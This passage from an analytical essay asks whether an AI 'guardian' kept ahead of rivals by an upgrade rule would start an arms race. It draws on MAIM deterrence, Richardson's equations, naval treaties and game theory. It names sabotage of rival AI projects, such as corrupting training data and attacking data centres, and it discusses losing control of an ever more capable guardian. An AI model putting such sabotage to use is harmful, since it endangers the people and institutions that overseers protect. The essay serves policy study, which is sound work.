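Neyman suggests that the United States and China might each build their own watchman if they cannot agree on one system. The Chinese watchman could oversee America and its allies, and the American one could oversee everybody else. He leaves open what happens when the two disagree, for example if the American watchman tries to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tries to stop the American one from intervening.

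The variant also removes the decisive lead. If each watchman had to be twice as capable as the strongest system it oversees, an American watchman at 20 would require a Chinese one at 40, which would require an American one at 80. No pair of levels satisfies both requirements, so two watchmen that tried to follow the rule would race. The governments would have to settle for parity, and each would worry that the other was about to pull ahead. Goertzel's assurance that a guardian without equals has no need to compete for power would no longer apply.

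One commenter, who had a similar idea called "Guardian AI", discusses a council of such systems that would answer to the world powers. The powers would be tempted to quietly leave the council and try to gain a decisive lead, so it would have to watch its own founders constantly. The commenter calls this the "Cutthroat Path" and thinks it might work as a temporary step but would not be stable for long. Another commenter would give each watchman a separate territory and let people move to the one they prefer, so that each watchman only has to outmatch what is inside its own borders. Some watchmen would let dangerous AIs develop, which the commenter accepts in order to avoid a single global authority.

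### Keeping a lead by watching factories

A guardian can keep its lead by restricting its rivals rather than by being cleverer than they are. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) is about colonies around other stars, which are too far apart for any central government to punish wrongdoing in time. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, which would keep a decisive advantage over the colony that grew around it. To do so, it might monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new superintelligences, making sure that each new one was either aligned with it or unable to interfere. Probes could leave the colony only with a copy of the nightwatchman on board.

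Even a very intelligent AI may be unable to interfere if it lacks factories, rockets and large amounts of computing power. So a guardian that controls who can build those things could perhaps keep its own intelligence fixed while other systems improved, which would make an upgrade rule less important. But this control would require surveillance. Forethought thinks the guardian might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

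The colony's nightwatchman has two advantages that a guardian on Earth would lack. It arrives with the first probe, so no one is there to resist it. The second advantage comes from the proposal's suggestion to wait until technology is close to its limits before settling space. Few inventions would then remain that could overturn the nightwatchman's lead. On Earth, several states already own data centres and nuclear weapons, and new methods appear every few months. A guardian on Earth would have to gain control of industry that others already own.

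### Before anyone has a decisive lead

Rivals can hit back while a guardian is still gaining its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think they would, at least against a project that threatened to dominate them. A state that races to superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and everyone else if it keeps control. Other powers therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, whichever outcome they expect. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other.

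The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would start by reading a laboratory's internal messages. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, leaving the developers unsure whether anyone had attacked them. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would follow, then missile strikes on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are difficult to protect. The paper estimates that burying one deep underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that the total cost would run to several hundred billion dollars. It recommends that states spell out these stages in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless consumer service by mistake.

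Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. They say such a programme assumes that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". A government that builds a guardian to police all the others makes the same assumption, even if its motives are good.

Critics have raised several objections to the idea, the first of which concerns what should trigger sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress comes in small steps, none of them obviously worth a war. Hendrycks has proposed treating an intelligence recursion as the red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis objects that this comes very late, when little may separate permitted work from a decisive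 advantage. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt the recursion. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying where the line is, and no one has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. An attack on the grid is an easier case than an AI project, though, because a national blackout is a single event that everybody notices.

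A second dispute is whether sabotage would achieve much. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers save copies of their work, so they can restore one made before an attack. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects, but both continue more slowly, though he admits the sample is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a few months' delay is worth much. He also notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly guessing that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

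Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. They argue that such a state has to divert money from research to protection, has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and leaves no doubt about its intentions when it ignores every warning. The original paper makes a stronger claim, that a state can expect rivals to disable its project.

States might also hesitate to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document saying the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Even a believable threat may not deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged,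 so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, since MAIM works by disrupting a project in advance, not by retaliating afterwards. That answers the objections that nobody could trace an attack or strike back after one, but it doesn't remove the fear that the sabotaged state would retaliate.

The critics are probably right that sabotage could not permanently stop a determined superpower. They are less convincing that nobody would try it, and a guardian has to plan for attacks if its operators expect even occasional ones.

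### Whether each upgrade would invite sabotage

In the earlier example, the rival goes from 10 to 12, so the operators raise the guardian from 20 to 24. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, says that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's endangers the state, however capable either AI is. By that test, the upgrade is not a new bid for dominance, because it only restores the old ratio. The operators made that bid when they first built the guardian, and a rival that tolerated it then has little new reason to attack.

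But a factor of two means different things at different levels of capability. Among fairly weak systems it might mean finding software flaws faster, while among much stronger ones it might mean being able to locate every missile submarine, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among the "superweapons" that could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent. An upgrade that reaches that point is a bid for dominance even if the ratio has not changed. Operators may also fail to foresee it, since MIRI notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at identifying software vulnerabilities.

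The method of upgrading also matters. If the operators let the guardian design its own successor, they start an intelligence recursion and cross the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, even if the gain is small. Neyman's watchman is meant to design its own successor. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the stand-off will end with a slow recursion supervised by several powers, so a jointly controlled watchman might still be acceptable, but a guardian that belongs to one government would not be.

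A rival that wanted to attack would probably do so just after its own advance, when it stands at 12 and the guardian is still at 20. The operators would most want to protect the guardian then. However, MAIM only works while projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. They warn that even rumours of a heavily fortified data centre could alarm a rival. A guardian has a decisive lead only if rivals cannot disable it, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent anyone from building such a guardian. The operators would therefore have to secure the guardian while rivals are watching and can still disable it.

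Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would lower the stakes instead. They think states race all-out because they expect the first to build highly capable AI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they want to deter conflict by making states more resilient. If states came to believe that they could ride out a rival's breakthrough, they would have less reason to race or attack. But a guardian can have a decisive lead only if such an advantage exists, so anyone who promotes such a guardian confirms the belief that Frelinger and Mueller blame for the race.

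Sabotage alone does not make an arms race. If an attack knocks the guardian from 24 down to 21, the operators have to repair the damage, but they have no reason to go above 24. Preparing for sabotage, however, can look a lot like racing. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, and as AI takes over more of both hacking and defence, the best saboteur may be whoever has the best AI. A rival that strengthens its AI for sabotage triggers the upgrade rule, just as a rival that wants to overtake the guardian does. The size of this effect depends on the kind of sabotage. Bribing an employee takes hardly any AI capability, while breaking into a network that the guardian defends might take nearly as much as the guardian has.

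## How strong the reactions must be for the race to run away

A rival may build better AI because it fears the guardian, wants to sabotage it, or sees a market for better AI. For premise 3, the reason matters less than how much the rival builds in response to the guardian's gains. In the earlier example with a margin of two, the race died out when rivals added one unit for every four the guardian gained, but never settled when they added two for every four. The same arithmetic applies to any margin and any size of response, and it comes from one of the oldest mathematical models of an arms race.

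### Richardson's two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts that he began writing equations for the causes of war while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows two countries' levels of arms, x and y, over time. In letters that leave k free for the superiority margin, the equations are:

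```
dx/dt = p·y − m·x + g
dy/dt = q·x − n·y + h
```

The left-hand sides are how fast each country adds arms. The reaction coefficients p and q measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arsenal. The fatigue coefficients m and n measure how much the burden of each country's own arsenal slows its buildup. The grievance terms g and h cover hostility that does not depend on the other side's weapons, such as an old quarrel over territory. They are negative when a country feels goodwill.

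Suppose p is 0.3, m is 0.2 and there are no grievances. The first country keeps adding arms as long as 0.3y is greater than 0.2x, and it stops when x is one and a half times y. So p/m is the ratio of its own arms to its opponent's that the first country wants, and q/n is the equivalent ratio for its opponent. If the first country gains an extra unit, its opponent wants q/n more units, and the first country then wants (p/m) × (q/n) more. If that product is less than 1, each reaction is smaller than the one before and the two arsenals settle. Textbooks usually write this condition as mn > pq, meaning that fatigue must outweigh reaction. If reaction outweighs fatigue and both sides have grievances, the arsenals grow without limit. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy.

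### The upgrade rule in the same terms

An upgrade rule sets the operators' half of this model. They want the guardian's capability, G, to be k times the rival's capability, R, with no added grievance term. The rival wants a fraction f of the guardian's capability, plus an amount b that it would build regardless of the guardian.

```
G = k × R
R = f × G + b
```

Together these give R = b / (1 − kf). The product kf is the loop gain, the factor by which one full round of action and reaction multiplies an initial increase. It corresponds to (p/m) × (q/n) in Richardson's model.

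As an illustration, suppose the margin is 1.5 and the rival would build 10 units anyway. The rival starts at 10 and the guardian at 15. In each round, the rival responds to the guardian, and then the operators raise the cap.

| Response ratio (f) | Loop gain | Rival after 5 rounds | Rival after 20 rounds | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Rival 10, guardian 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33 | 40 | Rival 40, guardian 60 |
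| 0.6 | 0.90 | 47 | 89 | Rival 100, guardian 150 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 68 | 357 | Never |

At f = 0.7 the formula gives the rival a capability of minus 200, which only means that no real level satisfies both sides.

A margin of 1.5 leaves the rival at most two thirds of the guardian's capability. If the rival is content with less than that, the race settles. If it insists on more, the two demands are incompatible and each side keeps reacting to the other. In general, the race runs away when f, the fraction of the guardian's capability that the rival aims for, is greater than 1/k, where k is the guardian's required margin. A guardian that must be twice as capable as its rival can tolerate a rival that aims for anything under half, but one that must be ten times as capable can tolerate only a rival that aims for under a tenth. Requiring a large lead so that the guardian can enforce its rules therefore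 lowers the threshold for a runaway race, although a rival that far behind might give up, which would reduce f.

Premise 3 is stronger than the critic needs. With a loop gain of 0.9, the race ends, but the guardian finishes at 150, ten times the level it would have reached if rivals had ignored it. If people can control a guardian only up to a capability of 100, they still lose control of it. A defender of stepwise upgrades therefore has to show that the loop gain is well below 1, and small errors in estimating it have large effects on the guardian's final capability. If the true response ratio were 0.65 instead of 0.6, the guardian would settle at 600.

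The loop gain also doesn't measure how fast the race moves, since it describes only what happens in each round. If each side waits three years to see what the other has finished, twenty rounds take sixty years, and governments will have changed their minds long before then. If a round takes four months, twenty rounds take less than seven years.

Three rivals can be unstable together even when every pair is stable, as Smith notes of countries. Suppose a guardian with a margin of 1.5 faces two equally strong rivals. Each rival adds 0.4 for every unit the guardian gains and 0.5 for every unit the other rival gains. The loop between the guardian and either rival has a gain of 0.6, and the loop between the rivals has a gain of 0.25, both below 1. But if both rivals grow by one unit, the guardian grows by 1.5, and each rival then adds 0.6 because of the guardian and 0.5 because of the other rival.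 The total of 1.1 is more than the original unit, so the race runs away. Operators who studied their relationship with each government separately would miss this.

### Telling a spiral from background growth

Background growth is a rise in b. If b rises by 20 per cent a year and the rival ignores the guardian completely, the rule raises the cap by 20 per cent a year. If the rival does react but the loop gain stays constant and below 1, the cap eventually grows at the same rate, though from a higher level, so the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the rival is reacting.

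The example below compares a rival that reacts (f = 0.5) with one that does not (f = 0). The margin is 1.5, and the figures are for each case after it has had time to settle.

| | Reactive rival | Indifferent rival |
|---|---|---|
| What it would build anyway (b) | 10 | 40 |
| Levels at the start | Rival 40, guardian 60 | Rival 40, guardian 60 |
| b rises by 20 per cent and the operators follow the rule | Rival 48, guardian 72 | Rival 48, guardian 72 |
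| b rises by 20 per cent but the guardian stays at 60 | Rival 42, guardian 60 | Rival 48, guardian 60 |

The two rivals look alike until the guardian stops upgrading. Telling them apart requires watching what they do when the guardian's capability changes for a reason unrelated to rivals, such as a fire in a data centre or a failed safety test. If rivals who know about the delay then advance more slowly than they had planned, they were reacting to the guardian.

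A rival that speeds up after an upgrade may not be reacting to it. Under the rule, an upgrade happens because a rival was already growing, and that growth may simply have continued. Expectations also make reactions harder to measure, because a rival may respond to an upgrade it foresees before it happens, or ignore a pause it expects to be short. Internal documents could help if they show that a government sets its targets as a share of the guardian's capability. Public statements are less reliable, as the German navy's example shows.

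### Navies with written standards

Naval history is a good test of the arithmetic because some governments declared how many battleships they wanted for each one their rivals had. In 1889 Britain adopted the two-power standard, which required its fleet to be at least as large as the next two navies combined. Smith cites this policy as a real example of a Richardson reaction function.

Britain's two-power standard, which required a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, works a little differently from a fixed margin. If those two navies have 20 and 10 battleships, Britain needs 30, or 1.5 times as many as its strongest rival. But if the stronger rival builds one more, Britain adds only one. The race runs away only if the two rivals together want more than one new ship for each new British ship. The standard was originally aimed at France and Russia, and the contest with them ended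 mainly because they stopped being likely enemies. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan destroyed most of Russia's battle fleet.

By then Germany was the main concern. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, had pushed through laws in 1898 and 1900 for a much larger fleet. He planned to have two German capital ships for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. He wanted a fleet that had a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and could therefore press Britain into treating Germany as an equal.

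The Spectator (1912) reported that in March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, replaced Britain's two-power standard with a 60 per cent superiority over Germany, because the German navy had become the largest on the Continent. He also argued that building a ship before it was needed was wasteful, since nearly three years of its useful life passed during construction. A defender of stepwise upgrades could make much the same argument against raising a guardian's cap early.

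Churchill's 60 per cent superiority makes k equal to 1.6, and Tirpitz's ratio makes f about 0.67, so the loop gain was about 1.07. In other words, Churchill's margin left Germany 62.5 per cent of the British fleet, but Tirpitz wanted 66.7 per cent. Churchill also threatened to build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme, which would have raised the gain to about 1.33.

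At a gain of 1.07, the race was only just unstable. An initial increase of one ship would lead to a total of about 18 added ships after twelve steps, compared with 12 at a gain of exactly 1 and about 8 at a gain of 0.93. These totals don't look dramatically different over a dozen years. The number of rounds each country was willing to pay for mattered at least as much as whether the gain was above or below 1.

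Neither Britain nor Germany followed its ratio mechanically. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, claims that Britain at first did not take his programme seriously because it thought Germany lacked the money and skill to build a first-class fleet. He had his own reputation to defend, but if he was right, Britain's early response was close to zero. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new type of battleship that made all previous designs obsolete and so wiped out its own advantage, as Sandhaus notes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. A speaker in the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* says that Britain had ten ships of the new type finished or under construction in 1907 against Germany's five, and that this lead had shrunk every year since. Operators who invent a new kind of capability for their guardian could lose an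 existing lead in the same way once rivals copy the capability.

Churchill kept his margin, at least on paper. In Hansard (1913), he confirmed that Britain would have 60 per cent more completed Dreadnoughts than Germany at the end of March 1913. By then Germany had largely stopped contesting the margin. In February Tirpitz told a parliamentary budget committee that an agreement on the strength of the two navies would be welcome, and newspapers took him to accept a ratio of ten to sixteen. A New York Times report from that week, reprinted on a history blog as *Germany Accepts British Fleet Ratio* (2013), describes this as a triumph for Churchill and quotes a comment that the two countries were now much nearer to "an actual, though not a formal, understanding".

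With ten German ships to sixteen British ones, f is 0.625 and the loop gain is 1. At that value neither side has a reason to add ships because of the other, although both fleets still grow if Germany wants more ships for its own reasons. Money was the main reason f fell. Britain had shown that it would outbuild Germany, and the German army needed funds to prepare for a land war against France and Russia. These pressures stopped the naval race the year before the war began.

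The newspaper comment is also relevant to recognising a reaction. Until 1913 the German government claimed that it drew up its naval programme without regard to other countries' actions. Taken literally, that would put all German building into b and none into f, but Tirpitz had planned his fleet as a fraction of Britain's from early on.

The United States and Japan had a similar dispute at the Washington conference of 1921–22. The Americans proposed ten of their capital ships to six Japanese ones, and Japan's naval experts wanted seven. The Americans thus wanted a margin of 1.67 and the Japanese a response ratio of 0.7, and multiplying the two gives a loop gain of 1.17. The one ship in dispute mattered because Japanese planners thought that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 1.5 times as large as the defending fleet. With ten ships, the Americans would have 1.67 times as many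 as a Japanese fleet of six, enough to attack by that reckoning, but only 1.43 times as many as a fleet of seven.

Japan gave way. Its navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget, the United States could easily have outbuilt it, and the American promise about the Pacific islands made a smaller fleet safer. American codebreakers had also read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that Tokyo would settle for six. The treaty stopped most battleship building for over a decade but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the competition shifted to them. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the system, and after the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, it built the largest battleships in history.

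| Contest | Margin (k) | Response ratio (f) | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, declared aims in 1912 | 1.60 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Britain and Germany, ratio of February 1913 | 1.60 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| United States and Japan, opening demands in 1921 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| United States and Japan, treaty of 1922 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In both contests the stronger side kept its margin and the weaker side reduced its demand. This is mildly encouraging for guardians with an upgrade rule, since it means a loop gain above 1 need not last. But the weaker navies gave way because ships were expensive and their opponents could plainly afford more of them. A rival that can steal or copy a leading AI model is under much less financial pressure. Both sides could also count each other's battleships, while a guardian's operators can only estimate a rival's capability.

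### What the statistics show

Two naval disputes are not much evidence, and researchers have tried to test Richardson's model more systematically. Richardson began with the military spending of the two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew exponentially, and he took this growth as support for his model. The support is weak because reactive and indifferent rivals can look alike, as in the illustration above. Smith points out that spending may also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as arms manufacturers and the officials who depend on them, or because both countries are responding to a third. Richardson himself noted that other wars had no arms race before them.

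Later studies mostly test whether one country's spending rises after its rival's does, controlling for other influences such as national income. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, review the problems with such estimates. According to Smith's later summary, they found, as most other surveys do, limited evidence that any stable Richardson-type equation describes how countries' military spending or capabilities interact. Nikolaidou and Smith, in *Arms race models econometric applications*, also call the results on real data disappointing.

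India and Pakistan are one of the better cases for the model. According to Smith, their spending between 1962 and 1997 showed more signs of a stable action-reaction process, but the relationship seems to have broken down after that, around the time both countries became openly nuclear powers. But Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports that researchers studying their military spending had not agreed on whether the two were in an arms race at all.

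The trouble comes partly from the many choices researchers have to make before they can estimate anything. They can measure spending in constant dollars or as a share of the economy, or they can count warheads, and the answer may change with the exchange rate they use. Two countries may also get very different forces for the same money. Smith warns that the model is vague enough for researchers to keep adjusting these choices until the result confirms what they already believed. If an estimate fails, the model may be wrong, or only one of the choices may be.

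Some scholars reject the action-reaction account. Smith quotes the German political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who thought research on the origins of weapons had shown the account to be "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and blamed each country's own armaments policy instead. If the same is true of AI, most of the rise in a guardian's cap would be drift.

The poor statistical results show that f changes over time, not that reactions are weak. Both naval disputes also suggest that a value of f measured in one decade is unreliable in the next. This is a problem for the designer of an upgrade rule, because the rule's safety depends on f, which may change as soon as a rival gets a new government or a new weapon.

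### Rivals that stop to think

Richardson said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon similarly criticizes such models because their states react automatically and never make a decision. This description fits a guardian's operators rather well, because they follow the upgrade rule, but it fits rivals less well, since they can work out in advance where a race would lead.

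Game theory treats each side's action as a choice. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first uses this game to describe how supporters of an AI race see the world, then revises the pay-offs in three steps. Both countries face the same pay-offs, and higher numbers are better.

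| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner gets a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it makes catastrophes such as nuclear war and the loss of control over AI more likely. They lower the value of racing alone because the leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, especially if others can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the value of mutual restraint because countries that hold back can also cooperate on safety and check one another's projects. The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same.

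Holding back becomes clearly attractive only with the last revision, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. In the third version, a country gets 3 whether it races or not if the other holds back, but if the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It never loses by racing and sometimes gains, so a cautious government would still race. Once mutual restraint is worth 5, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the ranking of the numbers is meaningful, so the one in three is just an illustration. But their case still depends on cooperation being available and worth a lot.

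They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race. They leave open the possibility that a race ends in human extinction, which may be worse than losing to an adversary. If "both race" were worth less than 0 in the last version, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

These games and Richardson's equations have opposite implications for an upgrade rule. A rival that expects the guardian to match it can choose only between mutual restraint and a mutual race, and in all four versions mutual restraint is worth more. In Richardson's model, a stronger response from the operators makes the race harder to stop. A high margin may therefore deter a rival that believes the rule and cares mainly about its relative position, but with any other rival it can raise the loop gain.

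### Races that somebody can win

In Richardson's model, no side ever wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race, strictly speaking, needs a finishing point, and they say there is no such thing as a GDP race. For AI, they think the only plausible finishing point is a decisive lead.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this idea in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. In the model, the danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how much each team dislikes the others winning. More surprisingly, it also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a competitor is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing about its competitors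 has less to gain from any particular risk.

The harm in such a race comes from lost caution, so a loop gain below 1 offers little protection. Suppose f is 0.5 and the margin is 1.5, so the rival will settle at 40 and the guardian at 60. If the first system to reach 50 gives its owner a decisive lead, each side will want to get there first, and the operators may skip safety tests that would delay them by a month, even though the race would have settled at 60.

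It is uncertain whether AI has a finishing line like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive lead may depend on how far the leader is ahead of its competitors, rather than on reaching a particular level of capability. In their example, a system at level 30 might dominate competitors at level 15 but not competitors just behind it. The contest would then have no fixed finishing line, but keeping a wide enough lead would be a way of winning. An upgrade rule with a large margin requires the operators to keep such a lead.

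### Where the race starts

Richardson's fatigue terms assume that an arsenal becomes more of a burden as it grows. For AI the opposite could be true, since a more capable system can help build the next one. Smith mentions Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator's argument that technologies with increasing returns would mean the end of Richardson's approach. A race could then have several possible resting points, and arms control might move it from a high one to a low one. The leader's advantage would tend to grow, and weaker opponents would have a reason to switch to other methods, such as terrorism.

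A recent model of cyberattacks shows how the outcome can come to depend on the starting point. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a contest in which attackers and the defenders of banks both use AI agents. The authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they write only for themselves. They name Richardson's equations as the direct ancestor of theirs:

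```
da/dt = a × (μ·e^(−θP) − δ)
dP/dt = π − ξ·a
```

Here a is the attackers' capability and P is the defenders' stock of prevention, which grows when they remove dangerous options, for example by withdrawing a password that would let an AI agent move money. Without prevention, the attackers' capability grows at the rate μ and decays at the rate δ. Prevention slows that growth by an amount that depends on θ, because capability is worth less when there is less to attack. The defenders add prevention at a steady rate π, but the attackers open up new weak points at a rate of ξ per unit of capability.

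With the paper's illustrative values, the two sides balance at only one point, an attacker capability of 0.6 and a prevention stock of about 1.6. This balance is unstable, and a dividing line runs through it. If the contest starts on one side of the line, prevention outpaces the attackers and their capability dwindles away, but if it starts on the other, the attackers use up the stock of prevention and their capability then grows without limit. Richardson's runaway case also has an unstable balance point, but when both sides have grievances it lies at negative levels of arms, so every real starting point leads to a runaway race. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the same equations and coefficients can produce either result, and a defender who acts early may succeed with methods that would fail a few years later.

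In their model, a defensive upgrade can also make a rival build less. In a separate calculation, the attackers choose how much to invest in capability, and their best choice falls from 4.0 to 0.07 as the stock of prevention rises, so f in the upgrade rule is negative. This applies only to upgrades that remove what the attackers hoped to gain.

In the model, monitoring has to keep pace with the attackers' capability, so its total cost depends on how fast that capability grows. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the total is 5 if their capability does not grow and 50 if it grows by 9 per cent a year. Deleting a dangerous option altogether costs 2 in either case, although Nagaraj and Lee stress that the two measures achieve different things and that some options cannot be deleted. An upgrade rule resembles monitoring in this respect because it ties the guardian's capability to the rival's.

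Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, like those in the tables above. Their model has a single attacker and no chance events, and it does not let the defenders' AI capability, which an upgrade rule controls, evolve separately. They say the growth rate of the attackers' capability decides the outcome at each threshold, and nobody has yet measured that rate well enough to tell which side of the thresholds real systems are on.

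## Why capability increases are rarely reversed

Richardson's equations also work in the other direction. If a rival's own reasons for building weaken, it builds less. The operators can then lower the guardian's cap, which gives the rival less to react to, and both sides continue to come down. According to Premise 4, this does not usually happen, and the cap instead moves like a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way.

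In an upgrade rule, the catch is anything that lets a growing threat raise the cap but stops a shrinking threat from lowering it by as much. The two extreme cases, with k as the superiority margin, are:

```
Reversible cap = k × latest estimate of the strongest rival
One-way cap    = k × highest estimate so far
```

Real rules would probably fall somewhere in between. But a cap that is still high after a scare does not prove a ratchet. Suppose a scare raises the cap from 60 to 120, and it later falls only to 80. If background growth alone would have raised it to 80 by then, the scare had no lasting effect. To identify a ratchet, we would have to compare the cap with the level it would have reached without the scare, which nobody can observe.

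### Cap, use and stock

Operators who promise to reduce a guardian could mean lowering the cap, which changes only what they are allowed to run. They could also mean running a weaker system, which reduces the capability in use, or giving up the stock, meaning the knowledge and hardware that would let them run a stronger system again.

Capability in use is the quickest to change. An AI model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and operators can withdraw a set of weights in a day by going back to an older version. The training methods, the chips and the staff who know how to use them all remain, and the cap may too. In a quiet year, the operators might run a smaller, cheaper model under a cap of 120, and they could return to full strength without needing approval.

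The economic historian Robert Higgs makes a similar distinction in an encyclopedia entry at Econlib. He separates a government's size from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and from its power to coerce. The three can grow at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935 increased the American government's power and scope, but the pension system had no major effect on federal spending until two decades later. Similarly, an unused permission may be an upgrade that the operators have approved but not yet made.

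The stock is the hardest to remove. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a scale that runs from dismantling warheads while keeping everything else to abandoning the means of making them. He thinks no point on it is completely irreversible, because a determined enough state could probably rebuild. But he also stresses that a weapons complex lasts only if governments fund it, train recruits and refurbish equipment, and that specialists' unwritten practical know-how fades when they stop using it.

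Some of an AI developer's resources would also deteriorate, since chips wear out and teams disperse, but the model's weights would not. A stored copy would work as well after twenty years as on the first day, provided somebody still had machines to run it. Deleting every copy would be a more serious step, but developers who kept their data, code and chips could train the model again, probably more cheaply because they would know what had worked.

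Operators will agree fairly readily to withdraw a model if they can restore it within a day, but a withdrawal that is so easy to reverse will do little to reassure a rival.

### One scare under each kind of cap

The earlier example can illustrate what a one-way cap does. The guardian has a margin of 1.5, and its reactive rival wants half the guardian's capability plus the amount b. Suppose a new government in the rival country launches a crash programme that raises b from 10 to 20, and its successor cancels the programme.

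| | b | Rival | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| While the programme lasts | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| After cancellation, reversible cap | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| After cancellation, one-way cap | 10 | 70 | 120 |

With the guardian stuck at 120, the rival wants 60 units because of the guardian and 10 for its own reasons. It ends up with 70 instead of 40, although its own reasons are the same as before the programme. When the rival falls from 80 to 70, the threat seems to the operators to have barely eased, so the high cap appears justified. If they wait until the rival is back at 40 to lower the cap, they will wait forever, because the high cap keeps the rival at 70.

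A reversible cap takes time to come down. The rival's level falls to 70, the operators lower the cap to 105, the rival falls to 62.5, and so on. After five cuts the cap is about 74, and after ten it is about 63. The operators never set the cap below 1.5 times the rival's current level, so they don't have to cut first and trust the rival to follow.

A second crash programme of the same size would not raise a one-way cap again, because the cap is already at 120. The cap depends on the worst scare so far, not the number of scares. If the rival did not react to the guardian, the rival's capability would return to its original level on its own, leaving the guardian stronger than necessary but adding no threat.

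Political economists have described something like the reactive case. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a study of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s, in which each country's expansion is a crisis for the other. The study concludes that the two countries have less opportunity to scale back than a single country whose crisis ends. It relies on one pair of countries, and as the naval cases showed, reactions are hard to separate from growth that would have happened anyway.

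### What governments keep after a crisis

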